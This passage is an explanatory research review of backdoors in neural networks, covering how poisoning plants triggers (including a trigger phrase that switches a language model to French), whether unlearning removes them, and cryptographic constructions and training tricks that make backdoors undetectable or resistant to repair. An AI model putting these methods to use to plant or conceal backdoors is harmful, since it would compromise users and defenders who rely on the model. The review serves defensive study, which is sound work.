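# Is a backdoor one trigger or a region inside the model, and how can a defender tell that it has been removed?

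## What a backdoor is, and two accounts of what must be removed

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs but produces an output the attacker chose when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a road-sign detector with a backdoor. They stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

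Training a model is expensive, so many users pay someone else to do it or download a finished model and adapt it. This gives an attacker a chance to plant a backdoor. Users then check the model's accuracy on held-out test data, which contain no triggers. When Gu and colleagues planted backdoors in a network that classifies handwritten digits, its error rate on normal images rose by at most 0.17%, so a buyer who ran this check would have accepted it.

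A defender who suspects a backdoor wants to remove it and keep the model. To know whether the removal worked, the defender needs some idea of what had to be removed, and researchers disagree about this.

### How an attacker plants one

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means tampering with some of the training examples and leaving the training procedure alone. The simplest attack in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) uses CIFAR-10, a training set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacker picks 10% of them at random, pastes a white square of 3 by 3 pixels (nine of the photograph's 1,024) into the bottom-right corner of each, and changes the label to class 0, which is aeroplanes. The network then has to fit several thousand pictures of frogs, trucks and cats labelled "aeroplane". The one thing these pictures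 share is the square, so the easy way to fit them is to learn that the square means "aeroplane". The resulting network is about as accurate on untouched photographs as one trained on unaltered data (roughly 79% in both cases), but it classifies 97% of photographs with the square as aeroplanes.

To backdoor a language model, an attacker rewrites the text that follows the trigger, since there are no class labels to swap. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) cut selected passages of English web text after 25 to 50 words, inserted the phrase "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" and continued the passages in French. One in a hundred training examples contained this phrase. After 50 training steps, the model continued English text in French if the phrase appeared and in English otherwise.

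Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs with a given trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. To measure it for the white square, a tester stamps the square on test images and counts the "aeroplane" answers. For the French backdoor, Bouger and colleagues append the phrase to 1,000 unseen passages, have the model generate 25 tokens (word pieces) for each, and run a language-identification program on the output.

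ASR rarely falls to zero on image data. A tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images are aeroplanes, so a network that ignores the square completely still scores about 10%, which papers call chance level. Some papers exclude images of the target class, which lowers this floor. ASR also measures how a particular model responds to a particular trigger, so a low ASR for the white square doesn't show that other triggers would fail.

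### Four ways to mark an image

Most of the image experiments in this debate use some or all of four attacks.

- BadNets, the attack of Gu and colleagues, puts the same small patch on every poisoned image. The white square is an example.
- Blend mixes one fixed picture faintly into the whole image. It comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*; Abad and colleagues use a Hello Kitty picture at 20% strength.
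- WaNet adds nothing to the image and instead bends it slightly. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, choose one smooth warp and apply it to every poisoned image.
- Input-Aware uses a second neural network to draw a different trigger for each image, a method due to Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*.

BadNets and Blend therefore use one fixed pattern, and Input-Aware varies it by input. WaNet's rule is as fixed as a patch, because the attacker chooses a single warp and keeps it. But that warp changes different pixels in different photographs, which makes WaNet awkward to classify, and Abad and colleagues group it with the attacks whose trigger depends on the image.

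In both WaNet and Input-Aware, the attacker also trains the network to ignore patterns that resemble the trigger. Some training images keep their correct labels but carry a different warp (WaNet) or a trigger made for another image (Input-Aware). Nguyen and Tran added these images to WaNet because networks trained without them scored well on every test but had learned to detect small pixel artefacts left by the warping instead of the warp itself. A network can therefore learn a different pattern from the one the attacker intended, even when ASR is close to 100%.

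### Unlearning the trigger

A neural network works in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations, and the space of all such lists at a chosen layer is the feature space. In ResNet-18, one of the two image networks that Abad and colleagues test, a CIFAR-10 photograph enters as 3,072 numbers. The earlier layers reduce these to 512, which the final layer uses to compute a score for each class. Very different images can produce nearly the same 512 numbers.

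Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new data. People use it to adapt downloaded models, and it is also the main tool for repairing them. In trigger unlearning, the defender fine-tunes the model on inputs that carry the trigger but have their correct labels. Let f be the model, x an input with true label y, T(x) the same input with the trigger added, and t the attacker's target. Poisoning trains f(T(x)) towards t, and unlearning retrains it towards y. For the French backdoor, Bouger and colleagues keep the trigger phrase in the text and follow it with the original English.

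This works very well by the usual measure, attack success rate (ASR). In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues took a tenth of the original training data, added the trigger to a fifth of that sample, kept the correct labels, and fine-tuned for one pass. ASR fell from 99.90% to 0.29% on handwritten digits and from 97.40% to 0.19% on traffic signs. Fine-tuning on clean images alone left it at 93.37% and 95.69%, so in these models the improvement came from training on the trigger with the correct labels.

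Defenders seldom have the attacker's trigger, so Wang and colleagues also tried unlearning a reconstruction of it, which they found by searching for the smallest patch that makes the model give every input the same label. This brought the real trigger's ASR below 7% in all six of their models, although the reconstruction did not exactly match the real trigger.

### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples, an older problem, complicate the search for working patterns. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, by optimising against the model, so that the model errs. This can work even if nobody tampered with the training. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models", in contrast to the backdoors they were introducing.

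The standard way to make an adversarial example is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it central to research on robustness. To make a network call a cat an aeroplane, the attacker computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the aeroplane score, and moves every value a small fixed step in that direction. The attacker then moves any value that is too far from the original photograph back to the edge of the permitted range, and repeats the process, typically for tens or hundreds of rounds. Each round replaces the image x with Π(x + α·sign(∇J)), where J is the quantity to increase, α is the step size and Π is the return to the permitted range. A common limit is 8/255, meaning that no pixel value may move by more than 8 of its 255 levels, which is hard to see. The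 attack is targeted if the attacker aims at a chosen class, as here, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

Triggers are hard to distinguish from adversarial examples. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) point out in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* that an image with a trigger meets the formal definition of an adversarial example, since it has been changed by a bounded amount that alters the model's answer. Wang and colleagues offer two distinctions. An attacker has to put a backdoor into the model, but can make adversarial examples without that access. A trigger also works on any input, while an adversarial change is made for one image and fails on others.

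The distinction about access holds up, but it concerns the model's history, which a defender usually cannot see. The distinction about reuse has exceptions on both sides. Gu and colleagues mention that researchers had already found single perturbations that fool ordinary networks on many different images, and Input-Aware triggers are each made for one image and designed to fail on others. A defender who finds a pattern that makes a model classify cats as aeroplanes cannot tell from the pattern alone whether it is a planted trigger or a perturbation of the kind that fools ordinary networks.

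### The rival accounts

A backdoor can be understood as a learned connection between one pattern and one output, which we can call the one-link account. *Neural Cleanse* defines backdoors this way, saying that the unexpected behaviour occurs "if and only if a specific trigger" is present. The "only if" justifies the usual test of removal, because if nothing except the trigger produces the behaviour, a model that no longer responds to the trigger has no backdoor left. *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (2024) uses the same idea when it describes the purpose of unlearning as disrupting the "association or mapping" between trigger and behaviour. The one-link account also fits the common belief that only someone who knows the secret trigger can use a backdoor.

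Some evidence supports this account. Chen and colleagues illustrate their attack with a face-recognition system that identifies anyone wearing a certain pair of reading glasses as the target person, while a different pair has no effect. The WaNet network on CIFAR-10 classified 93.55% of randomly warped images correctly, compared with 94.15% of unwarped ones. But these glasses and warps were chosen without reference to the model, so their failure to trigger the backdoor is weak evidence about what a directed search would find. The reconstructed patches in *Neural Cleanse* also triggered backdoors, so the link cannot be to one exact set of pixels. A defensible version of the account would have to include close variants of the pattern.

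The region account supposes that the planted trigger has a great many such relatives, not all of them close. *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (Qiao, Yang and Li, 2019) proposed that the attacker's trigger is one point in a continuous set of patterns that all work. In Abad and colleagues' view, poisoned training creates a region in feature space that leads to the attacker's output, and the planted trigger is only one way of getting an input into it. They compare this to a hash function, which maps many possible inputs to few outputs, except that nobody has designed the backdoored network to prevent collisions. If they are right, unlearning blocks one way into the region but leaves the region in place. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) draws a matching distinction between whether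 a backdoor exists in a model and how far a given trigger activates it, which is what ASR measures.

A third possibility is that the other patterns are ordinary adversarial examples. They would then reach the attacker's class because a targeted search can push most networks towards most classes, and they would not be evidence about the backdoor. Both groups that found such patterns acknowledge this possibility. Sun and colleagues raise it against their own method, and Abad and colleagues concede that targeted PGD may be finding "arbitrary adversarial examples" that happen to land on the target class.

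Suppose a defender unlearns the planted trigger, confirms that its ASR has dropped to chance, and then searches again for patterns that produce the attacker's output. All three accounts are consistent with the drop, but they differ on what the search should find.

| Account | Fresh search on the defended model | Same search on a clean model | Is the attacker's class unusually easy to reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
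| One link | Finds nothing | Finds nothing | No |
| Region | Succeeds | Succeeds less often, or needs larger changes | Yes |
| Ordinary adversarial examples | Succeeds | Succeeds about as often | No |

The top row is too strict, since clean models do have adversarial examples. Someone who holds the one-link account will therefore expect the search to succeed to some degree. They will explain its successes as in the bottom row, by saying that the link is gone and the search is exploiting the fragility that every such network has. So a high success rate on the defended model cannot by itself show that the backdoor remains, and the claim of Abad and colleagues that the backdoor outlives its trigger depends heavily on how well the same search works on a clean model.

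The comparison also has to use a small enough limit on the pixel changes. If the limit is too large, targeted PGD can make almost any ordinarily trained image network predict almost any class. The attack then succeeds nearly 100% of the time on both the defended model and the clean one, so comparing them can't reveal a region even if there is one.

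## Theoretical arguments: does training on one trigger create a region?

A network that learns to label photographs with a white square "aeroplane" is trained on only that one trigger pattern. Anyone who claims that the backdoor is a region must explain why other patterns would work too. Abad and colleagues offer an explanation that starts with the definition of a trigger and ends with the weights of the network's last layer.

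### From one trigger to a region

They define a trigger as any function T that keeps the distance between an input x and the changed input T(x) below some small limit, and for which the network f nearly always gives T(x) the attacker's label t.

They then assume robustness, meaning that most small random changes leave a triggered image in the target class and a clean image in its own class. An attacker wants the trigger to survive compression and resizing, and users expect the same stability on clean images.

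Abad and colleagues notice that this seems to contradict their definition, because the trigger is itself a small change. Adding it to a clean image moves the image out of its class, and subtracting it from a triggered image restores the right label. They resolve this by pointing out that the definition covers only "most" small changes. A photograph made of 3,072 numbers can change in so many directions that a random change almost never resembles the trigger.

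Next they split the network in two, writing f(x) = g(φ(x)). The feature extractor φ turns a photograph into 512 features, and the classifier head g turns those into a label. The trigger makes g output t for most inputs, so they infer that it moves features into a region R_t where g outputs t. An alternative trigger is any other change that moves features into the same region.

The backdoor direction d is the average shift that the trigger causes in feature space, scaled to length one. The last layer computes the aeroplane score by multiplying the features by a list of weights, w, and adding a constant. We can split w into a part along d, of size v, and a remainder w′ perpendicular to d. If the trigger shifts an image's features by s, the aeroplane score changes by

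v(d·s) + w′·s.

Abad and colleagues find that v is large, and they expect the second term to be small because there are so many dimensions. If so, any change to the photograph that shifts its features along d will raise the aeroplane score, whatever the change looks like.

Many changes can do this because the network compresses its input. If φ were a linear map from 3,072 numbers to 512, there would be at least 2,560 independent ways to alter a photograph without changing its features. Adding any of these to the white square would give a new pattern with the same effect. A real network is not linear, but ResNet-18 is piecewise linear, so the count still holds for changes small enough to stay within one piece. Abad and colleagues make the point less formally, saying that a "contractive" network leaves several ways to produce the same shift.

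### A worked example

Suppose a model labels a photograph "aeroplane" once its features have moved more than 3 units along d, and the weight along d is 1. The white square moves them 5 units, and faint stripes move them 4. A tint and a slight blur move them 2 units each, or 4 units together.

| Change to the photograph | Effect on the score at first | After unlearning the square | With the weight along d set to zero |
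|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 5, works | 0.5, fails | 0, fails |
| Faint stripes | 4, works | 4, works | 0, fails |
| Tint and blur together | 4, works | 4, works | 0, fails |

Unlearning reduces the square's effect to 0.5, and its ASR falls to chance, but the other two routes still work. Setting the weight to zero blocks all three because the score no longer depends on movement along d, even though the square still moves the features by 5 units. This may reduce accuracy somewhat if the model also uses d to recognise real aeroplanes.

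The example assumes that unlearning changes the extractor so that the square no longer moves the features. But fine-tuning only rewards correct answers on photographs with the square, and cutting the weight from 1 to 0.1 could also produce those answers. The square's 5 units would then count for 0.5, as before, but the stripes' 4 units would count for only 0.4, and every route would be closed. The square's ASR would be the same either way. Whether unlearning leaves the region open therefore depends on where in the network training makes its changes, which the theory doesn't determine.

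### Gaps in the argument

Abad and colleagues write in their abstract that they "theoretically prove" that alternative triggers exist and are an inevitable consequence of backdoor training. The paper contains no theorem, and at the important steps they write "we interpret", "reasonable to expect" and "our assumption".

One of these steps is the claim that w′·s is small. For the planted trigger it averages exactly zero, because d is defined as the direction of the average shift and w′ is perpendicular to d. But it need not be small for other patterns, so a search for alternative triggers could raise the aeroplane score entirely through w′, without using the backdoor direction.

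The definition of R_t is a bigger problem. Abad and colleagues first define it as a subset of the features that g labels t, but in a later equation it is the whole set. Under the later definition, R_t is everything the network classifies as an aeroplane, including real aeroplanes, so every clean model has one. A defender who erased it would have a network that never classifies anything as an aeroplane.

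The rest of their paper depends on the narrower version. They distinguish a cat picture classified as "dog" through the backdoor from one classified that way through ordinary dog features, and they say that clean models have "no inherent backdoor region". But they never specify which part of the class's region belongs to the backdoor. Their evidence about clean models is that the planted patterns score at chance on them, but by their own reasoning a low ASR for one pattern cannot show that a region is absent.

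Their definition of a trigger doesn't involve training either, so a targeted PGD attack that succeeds on a clean model counts as a backdoor trigger even though nobody planted a backdoor.

The robustness assumption guarantees only that patterns close to the planted trigger also work. For example, an ordinary classifier could have a separate switch that forces the answer "aeroplane" whenever the nine corner pixels are all nearly white. This network meets the definition of a trigger and can meet both halves of the robustness assumption. Yet everything that activates the switch looks like a white square, so the assumptions do not imply that more distant triggers exist. Poisoned training may well produce something messier than a switch, but that is a claim about how networks learn, and testing it requires experiments.

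### Backdoors that no search can find

An attacker who builds a backdoor deliberately can make it much harder to trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) does this with digital signatures. A digital signature is a code attached to a message. Only the holder of a secret key can compute it, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.

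The backdoored classifier treats part of each input as a message and part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the message specifies. Otherwise it behaves like the original classifier. To use the backdoor, the key-holder overwrites the signature and one further bit that sets the answer, so an n-bit signature requires changing at most n + 1 bits.

A vast number of inputs trigger the backdoor, at least 2^(D−n) of those with D bits, because every message has a valid signature. But without the key, no efficient algorithm can find any input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree, even with access to all the weights. Seeing other people's triggered inputs doesn't help in making new ones. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, and most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

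This limits any test that searches for triggers. A fresh search on such a model will still find the original classifier's ordinary adversarial examples, about as often as it would on the original. A defender who compares the two models will conclude that the search found only ordinary adversarial examples, even though the backdoor is intact, so equal success on both models cannot rule out a backdoor in a model that came from a skilled attacker.

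Fine-tuning may not help either. The signature check fails on every input the defender has, and in most natural designs its gradients are then zero, so training leaves it unchanged. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also show how to make any network immune to gradient descent by running three copies and taking a majority vote. Changing any single weight then never changes the output, so every gradient is zero. A defender would probably notice this version, because fine-tuning would change nothing.

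The result requires the attacker to construct the network, whereas most of this debate concerns attackers who only poison the training data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues think that poisoning would probably leave detectable traces. The construction hides the working inputs, but someone who inspects the weights may be able to spot the signature check. We can therefore infer little from the construction about the CIFAR-10 networks of Abad and colleagues. It does show that other working inputs can exist even if a defender can't find them.

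Later work tries to hide the mechanism as well. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* already contains a version for simple networks with one layer of random features, in which the attacker tampers only with the random numbers and no efficient test can tell the resulting weights from normal ones. The trigger is one fixed vector added to any input, so anyone who sees an input with and without it can copy it. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) puts the signature check inside an obfuscated network, so reading the weights doesn't reveal the secret key. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) criticises both approaches because the random-feature proof needs weights drawn from a known distribution, which pre-trained models don't have, and obfuscation of this kind is still impractical.

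Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extend the theory to deep networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They point out a weakness in the random-feature backdoor: someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the key provides. In their own construction, the trainer secretly chooses a vector z such that x and x + z produce almost the same output for every input x. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm without access to z can find any pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. The backdoored weights follow almost the same distribution as honest ones, so even a detector with unlimited computing power can do only slightly better than guessing.

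They require a network whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers from a limited range. Most image classifiers don't fit this description. Bogdanov and colleagues mention more practical work from 2026, including *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, which covers convolutional networks and transformers. That paper shows that the backdoors survive several existing defences, which is weaker evidence than a proof.

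The collision result weakens Abad and colleagues' comparison with hash functions, because a random compressing layer resists collisions without anyone designing it to. Many inputs must share nearly the same features, but nobody can feasibly find two of them, so compression alone is a poor argument that anyone could find a trigger. The one-link account still has a problem, though, because an attacker only needs an input that the model classifies as an aeroplane, which is far easier to find than one that matches another input's features almost exactly.

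Honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs. The main difference is that the backdoored network's trainer knows one, so there may be nothing in the weights for a defender to remove.

### Triggers and natural features

A trigger can also be hard to identify because it looks like an ordinary part of the data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. The trained classifier was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat was added to a picture of something else. They also describe triggers that nobody planted. Adding a small picture of a tennis ball makes a classifier trained on unaltered ImageNet data predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 networks more likely to predict "deer".

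Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. They support this with examples, not an impossibility theorem. Their work is about finding poisoned examples in a training set rather than repairing a trained model, but the argument also applies to R_t. If a model treats hats as evidence for "cat", no boundary inside the cat region separates the attacker's part from the rest.

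Every defence therefore relies on an outside assumption. The assumption may be that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in feature space, that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean data. Attackers can violate each of these assumptions.

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when one more such example is added to the training set. If some other feature were stronger, they reason, it would make a better trigger than the planted one. They also assume that a linear function of which examples are in the training set closely predicts the model's outputs. Under these assumptions, and if the trigger is stronger than every other feature by a large enough margin, they prove that the solution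 to a particular optimisation problem is exactly the set of poisoned examples. Solving the problem exactly is infeasible at this scale, so they approximate the solution.

To test the first assumption, they trained 100,000 small networks for each of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, using a random half of the data for each network. In seven cases, the estimated strength separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly. In the eighth, 5% of the data was poisoned, and the networks could learn the trigger fully from half of those examples. Adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training each network on a random 30% of the data instead fixed this.

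Their measure compares models trained with more and fewer poisoned examples. We could use the same idea to give R_t the content it lacks, by saying that an input change uses the backdoor only if it works on the poisoned network and fails on the same network trained without the poisoned examples. A researcher who plants a backdoor can make that comparison, but a defender who has downloaded a finished model usually can't.

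### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone seeing them.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo some N but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. A user can compute x + y by choosing a random number u and having the program compute x + u, then y − u, then the sum of the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so a majority vote over many choices of u is almost certain to be right. This works even if the program always fails on the pair x and y, because it almost never has to add that pair.

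The same trick works on a suspect model if the true answers follow a simple rule. Suppose they are close to a linear function of the input, and the defender wants the answer for an input x* that an attacker may have chosen. The defender picks two random points on a line through x*, runs the model on them, and extrapolates linearly from the two outputs to x*. Repeating this and taking the median gives a reliable answer. The defender never runs the model on x*, so whatever the attacker did there doesn't affect the result.

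For some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues can produce an entirely new model. They call removal secure if the result is essentially the same whichever accurate model the defender started from. An attacker's choices then cannot carry over to the new model, so the defender does not have to check any trigger.

The guarantee has two conditions. The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check on a random sample. The true labels must also be close to a linear, polynomial or similarly simple function, with inputs spread evenly over their range, and the defender generally has to assume this without checking. Some such assumption is unavoidable, since Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that a method that worked for every kind of data could not, in general, be faster than training a new model from scratch.

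The basic linear method also amplifies errors. With n input dimensions, it guarantees an error of at most δ only if the suspect model's error is at most δ/(20n) on most inputs. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, so the model's error would have to be 61,440 times smaller than the error allowed in the defender's answer. The guarantee doesn't apply to the networks in this debate, because photographs are not spread evenly over all possible pixel values and their labels are not linear in the pixels.

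A more familiar defence is to make several copies of the input, add random noise to each, and average the model's answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that this neutralises triggers much smaller than the noise, provided the true answers vary smoothly. But an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers everywhere near x*, so that every noisy copy falls inside the corrupted region.

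The size of that region also matters if the defender tries to detect triggered inputs as they arrive instead of removing the backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this as a game. The attacker alters a function on at most a fraction ε of inputs, including one trigger picked at random. The defender receives either the altered function with the trigger or the original function with a random input, and has to tell which.

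With unlimited computing power, the defender can be almost sure of winning if and only if ε, the fraction of inputs that the backdoor affects, is much smaller than 1/V. V is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the available functions can label in every possible way. If V is a million, the backdoor must affect far fewer than one input in a million. With realistic computing power, and under cryptographic assumptions, no defence works for all functions that circuits of reasonable size can compute. Christiano and colleagues pick the trigger at random because an attacker who could choose it would find an undetectable backdoor too easy to insert, but real attackers usually do choose the trigger.

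## Searching for other inputs that set off the same backdoor

If a backdoor is a region inside the model, patterns other than the original trigger should also set it off, and a defender can check this directly by searching for them. The two studies that began this work, from 2019 and 2020, introduced the idea that a backdoor has many working triggers. They are now mostly of historical interest because their networks and attacks are simple by current standards.

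### A continuous set of patches

Qiao and colleagues planted a single 3 by 3 patch as the trigger in a CIFAR-10 network, then reconstructed the trigger many times from different random starting patterns. The reconstructed triggers varied a lot and together formed a continuous set. Many had a higher attack success rate than the original patch. Unlearning a reconstructed trigger sometimes worked well and sometimes failed because each run finds only one member of this set, which may be far from the planted trigger.

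They therefore tried to model the whole set, which they call the valid trigger distribution. Image generators normally learn from examples, but nobody, including the attacker, has a collection of working triggers. However, a defender can test any proposed patch by pasting it onto images and measuring the probability the model gives to the target class. Their algorithm, MESA (max-entropy staircase approximator), needs only this test.

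MESA trains a small network G, called the generator, to turn random numbers z into the 27 values of a patch (nine pixels in three colours). Training minimises

max(0, β − F(G(z))) − α·H.

Here F is the probability of the target class when the patch is on an image, β is a threshold such as 0.8, H estimates how varied the generator's patches are, and α is the weight given to variety. Once a patch reaches the threshold, the first term is zero, so making the patch stronger doesn't help, and the generator can improve only by spreading out over all the patches that pass. If α is zero, it produces a few nearly identical patches, and if α is too large, it includes many that don't work. Running MESA with thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 gives three roughly nested sets, which are the steps of the "staircase". The defender then repairs the model by trigger unlearning with patches drawn from the generator.

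Qiao and colleagues tested this on 51 triggers. Nine pixels can be coloured black or white in 512 ways, and 51 remain after leaving out rotations, reflections and colour inversions of the same pattern. They planted each trigger in its own network, repaired the network, and measured the planted trigger's ASR again.

| What the defender unlearned | ASR of the planted trigger |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.3–99.8% |
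| One reconstructed trigger | 2.4–51.4% |
| The whole distribution | 1.2–5.9% |

Unlearning the planted trigger itself left an average ASR of 2.4%, and the best MESA setting came close to this at 3.4%.

One of the 51 patterns was a checkerboard, and the network responded to it, to its inverse and to some patterns in between. The inverse differs from the original in all nine pixels, so the one-link account can't explain the response to it by pixel similarity. The account could still hold if the network had learned to detect a fine alternation of black and white, which both patterns contain.

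These patches are unlikely to be ordinary adversarial examples. Qiao and colleagues used MESA to search for patches targeting each of the ten classes in each network. The patches had an average attack success rate above 94.3% for the attacker's class and below 5.8% for every other class. Changing nine pixels is evidently too little to make a network reliably predict an ordinary class, so the attacker's class was unusually easy to reach, as we would expect if the backdoor is a region.

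However, Qiao and colleagues assumed that the defender knew the trigger's size, and they searched only 3 by 3 patches, so their results don't show whether stripes or a tint would also have worked. After each repair, they measured only the planted trigger and did not check whether unlearning it alone would have disabled the other triggers in the set.

### Patches read off adversarial examples

Sun and colleagues asked whether someone who has the model but not the trigger can use the backdoor. Their method starts from adversarial examples, which look like meaningless noise when made for an ordinary network. To get more readable ones, they "smoothed" the classifier by making many noisy copies of an image, cleaning each copy with a separate network, and combining the classifier's answers. Small changes no longer fool the smoothed classifier, and the larger changes that do fool it tend to have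 visible shapes.

For backdoored classifiers, these adversarial examples contained blotches of strong colour, often in the colours of the trigger. A person picked out a blotch and made a new patch from it, either by cropping it or by filling a square with its main colour. Sun and colleagues then pasted this patch onto other images and ran the original classifier on them, without the smoothing.

The experiments used classifiers for two or five classes of ImageNet photographs. The attacks were BadNets and two others in which the poisoned images keep plausible labels. All patches were 30 by 30 pixels.

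| Attack and number of classes | Planted trigger | New patch | Patch from MESA | Random crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 2 | 91.60% | 98.80% | 65.29% | 20.39% |
| BadNets, 5 | 72.60% | 89.20% | 43.60% | 11.02% |
| Hidden trigger, 2 | 94.00% | 99.80% | 54.92% | 14.93% |
| Hidden trigger, 5 | 74.55% | 82.30% | 50.29% | 14.32% |
| Clean label, 2 | 90.00% | 93.80% | 35.90% | 8.23% |
| Clean label, 5 | 58.95% | 67.90% | 40.05% | 18.02% |

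The new patch scored higher than the planted trigger in every row. The random crops came from the same adversarial examples but scored low, so the choice of blotch mattered. MESA did worse here than in its own paper, probably because it had to model 2,700 pixel values instead of 27.

The method also worked when the trigger was hard to spot. Sun and colleagues planted a black and white trigger in a classifier for pandas and aeroplanes, so its colours also occurred in the pandas. No clear blotches appeared, but a noisy crop that looked nothing like the trigger reached 88.60%, compared with 75.80% for the trigger.

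They also tested classifiers from TrojAI, a US government research programme that released rounds of clean and backdoored models for testing detectors. They had not planted these backdoors and did not know the exact triggers. Across 20 backdoored classifiers per round, their patches had an average ASR of 98.76% in the first round, then 95.23%, 88.04% and 82.20% as the attacks became more complex. These averages exclude backdoors triggered by image filters, because the method only makes patches.

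A person chooses the blotches, so the results could depend on the researchers' skill. To check this, five people with basic knowledge of machine learning tried the method on the easiest TrojAI round. Their patches reached 97% on backdoored classifiers and 6% on clean ones.

The ImageNet experiments probably make alternative triggers look easier to find than they usually are. For BadNets and the hidden-trigger attack, Sun and colleagues retrained only the last layer of AlexNet, a network from 2012. That layer could recognise the trigger only through features that the earlier layers already computed before the poisoning, such as areas of a certain colour, so any patch with those features would also set off the backdoor. A network with all its layers trained on the poisoned data could learn a more specific detector. The TrojAI results suggest that this only partly explains why alternative triggers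 were easy to find, since Sun and colleagues did not train those classifiers.

### How attackers can narrow the set

The poisoned data in these early experiments did not train the network to reject patterns that resembled the trigger. The WaNet and Input-Aware attacks already include such training, and two attacks from 2024 extend it.

*Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) first measures the "trigger effective radius", which is the smallest change to the trigger's own pixels that stops it working, averaged over many images. Among ten published attacks on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse generally detected those with a larger radius more easily (r² = 0.60). This makes sense because a search that moves in small steps is more likely to find a wide target than a narrow one.

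Their attack, GRASP, reduces the radius by also adding images to the training data in which the trigger is covered with random noise and the label is correct. A cat with the exact patch is labelled "aeroplane", but a cat with a noisy version is labelled "cat", so the network has to learn to distinguish the two patches. One noisy image for every ten ordinary poisoned ones was enough, and adding more did not reduce the radius further.

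GRASP made reconstructed triggers almost useless for repair. With a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues reconstructed the trigger using a method called TABOR, then trained the model to unlearn it. This lowered the planted trigger's ASR by 97.5 percentage points without GRASP and by 1.5 points with it. The patterns recovered from GRASP models barely overlapped the real trigger's position and worked nearly as well on clean models, so the searches probably found ordinary weaknesses rather than the backdoor.

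GRASP also made backdoors harder to detect. Zhu and colleagues scored detectors by how well they separated backdoored models from clean ones, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, GRASP reduced the score of Neural Cleanse from 79.9% to 54.7%. The score of Pixel, a newer detector, fell less, from 91.8% to 80.2%.

These results are relevant to Abad and colleagues' robustness assumption. GRASP triggers tolerate less noise than ordinary triggers but work about as well after everyday changes. After mild JPEG compression, the attack succeeded 69.4% of the time with GRASP and 71.4% without it. An attacker can therefore have a fairly practical trigger even if some slightly altered versions of it don't work.

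In *LOTUS*, Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2024) restrict the images on which a trigger works. They assume an attacker who controls the whole training process and wants the model to classify images of one class, say cats, as another. The attacker divides the cats into four groups by a secret rule and gives each group its own trigger, a small coloured polygon. The rule need not correspond to anything a person would notice. In one version, the attacker clusters the images by their features in an existing network, then trains a second classifier to assign new images to the clusters.

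Cheng and colleagues first poisoned each group with only its own trigger. Every trigger, and every combination of triggers, worked on all four groups, with an average attack success rate (ASR) of 97.94% and a minimum of 92.0%. So plain poisoning taught the network a much broader rule than the attacker intended. The backdoor spread to other images, but the test does not show that it spread to new patterns, because every pattern tested was made of planted triggers.

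To enforce the groups, they added correctly labeled images of cats with either another group's trigger or the right trigger plus a wrong one. The right trigger then worked on 91.40% of images and a single wrong trigger on 14.15%. Combinations almost never worked (0.02%), even when they included the right trigger, so adding a second polygon to a working trigger almost always disabled it.

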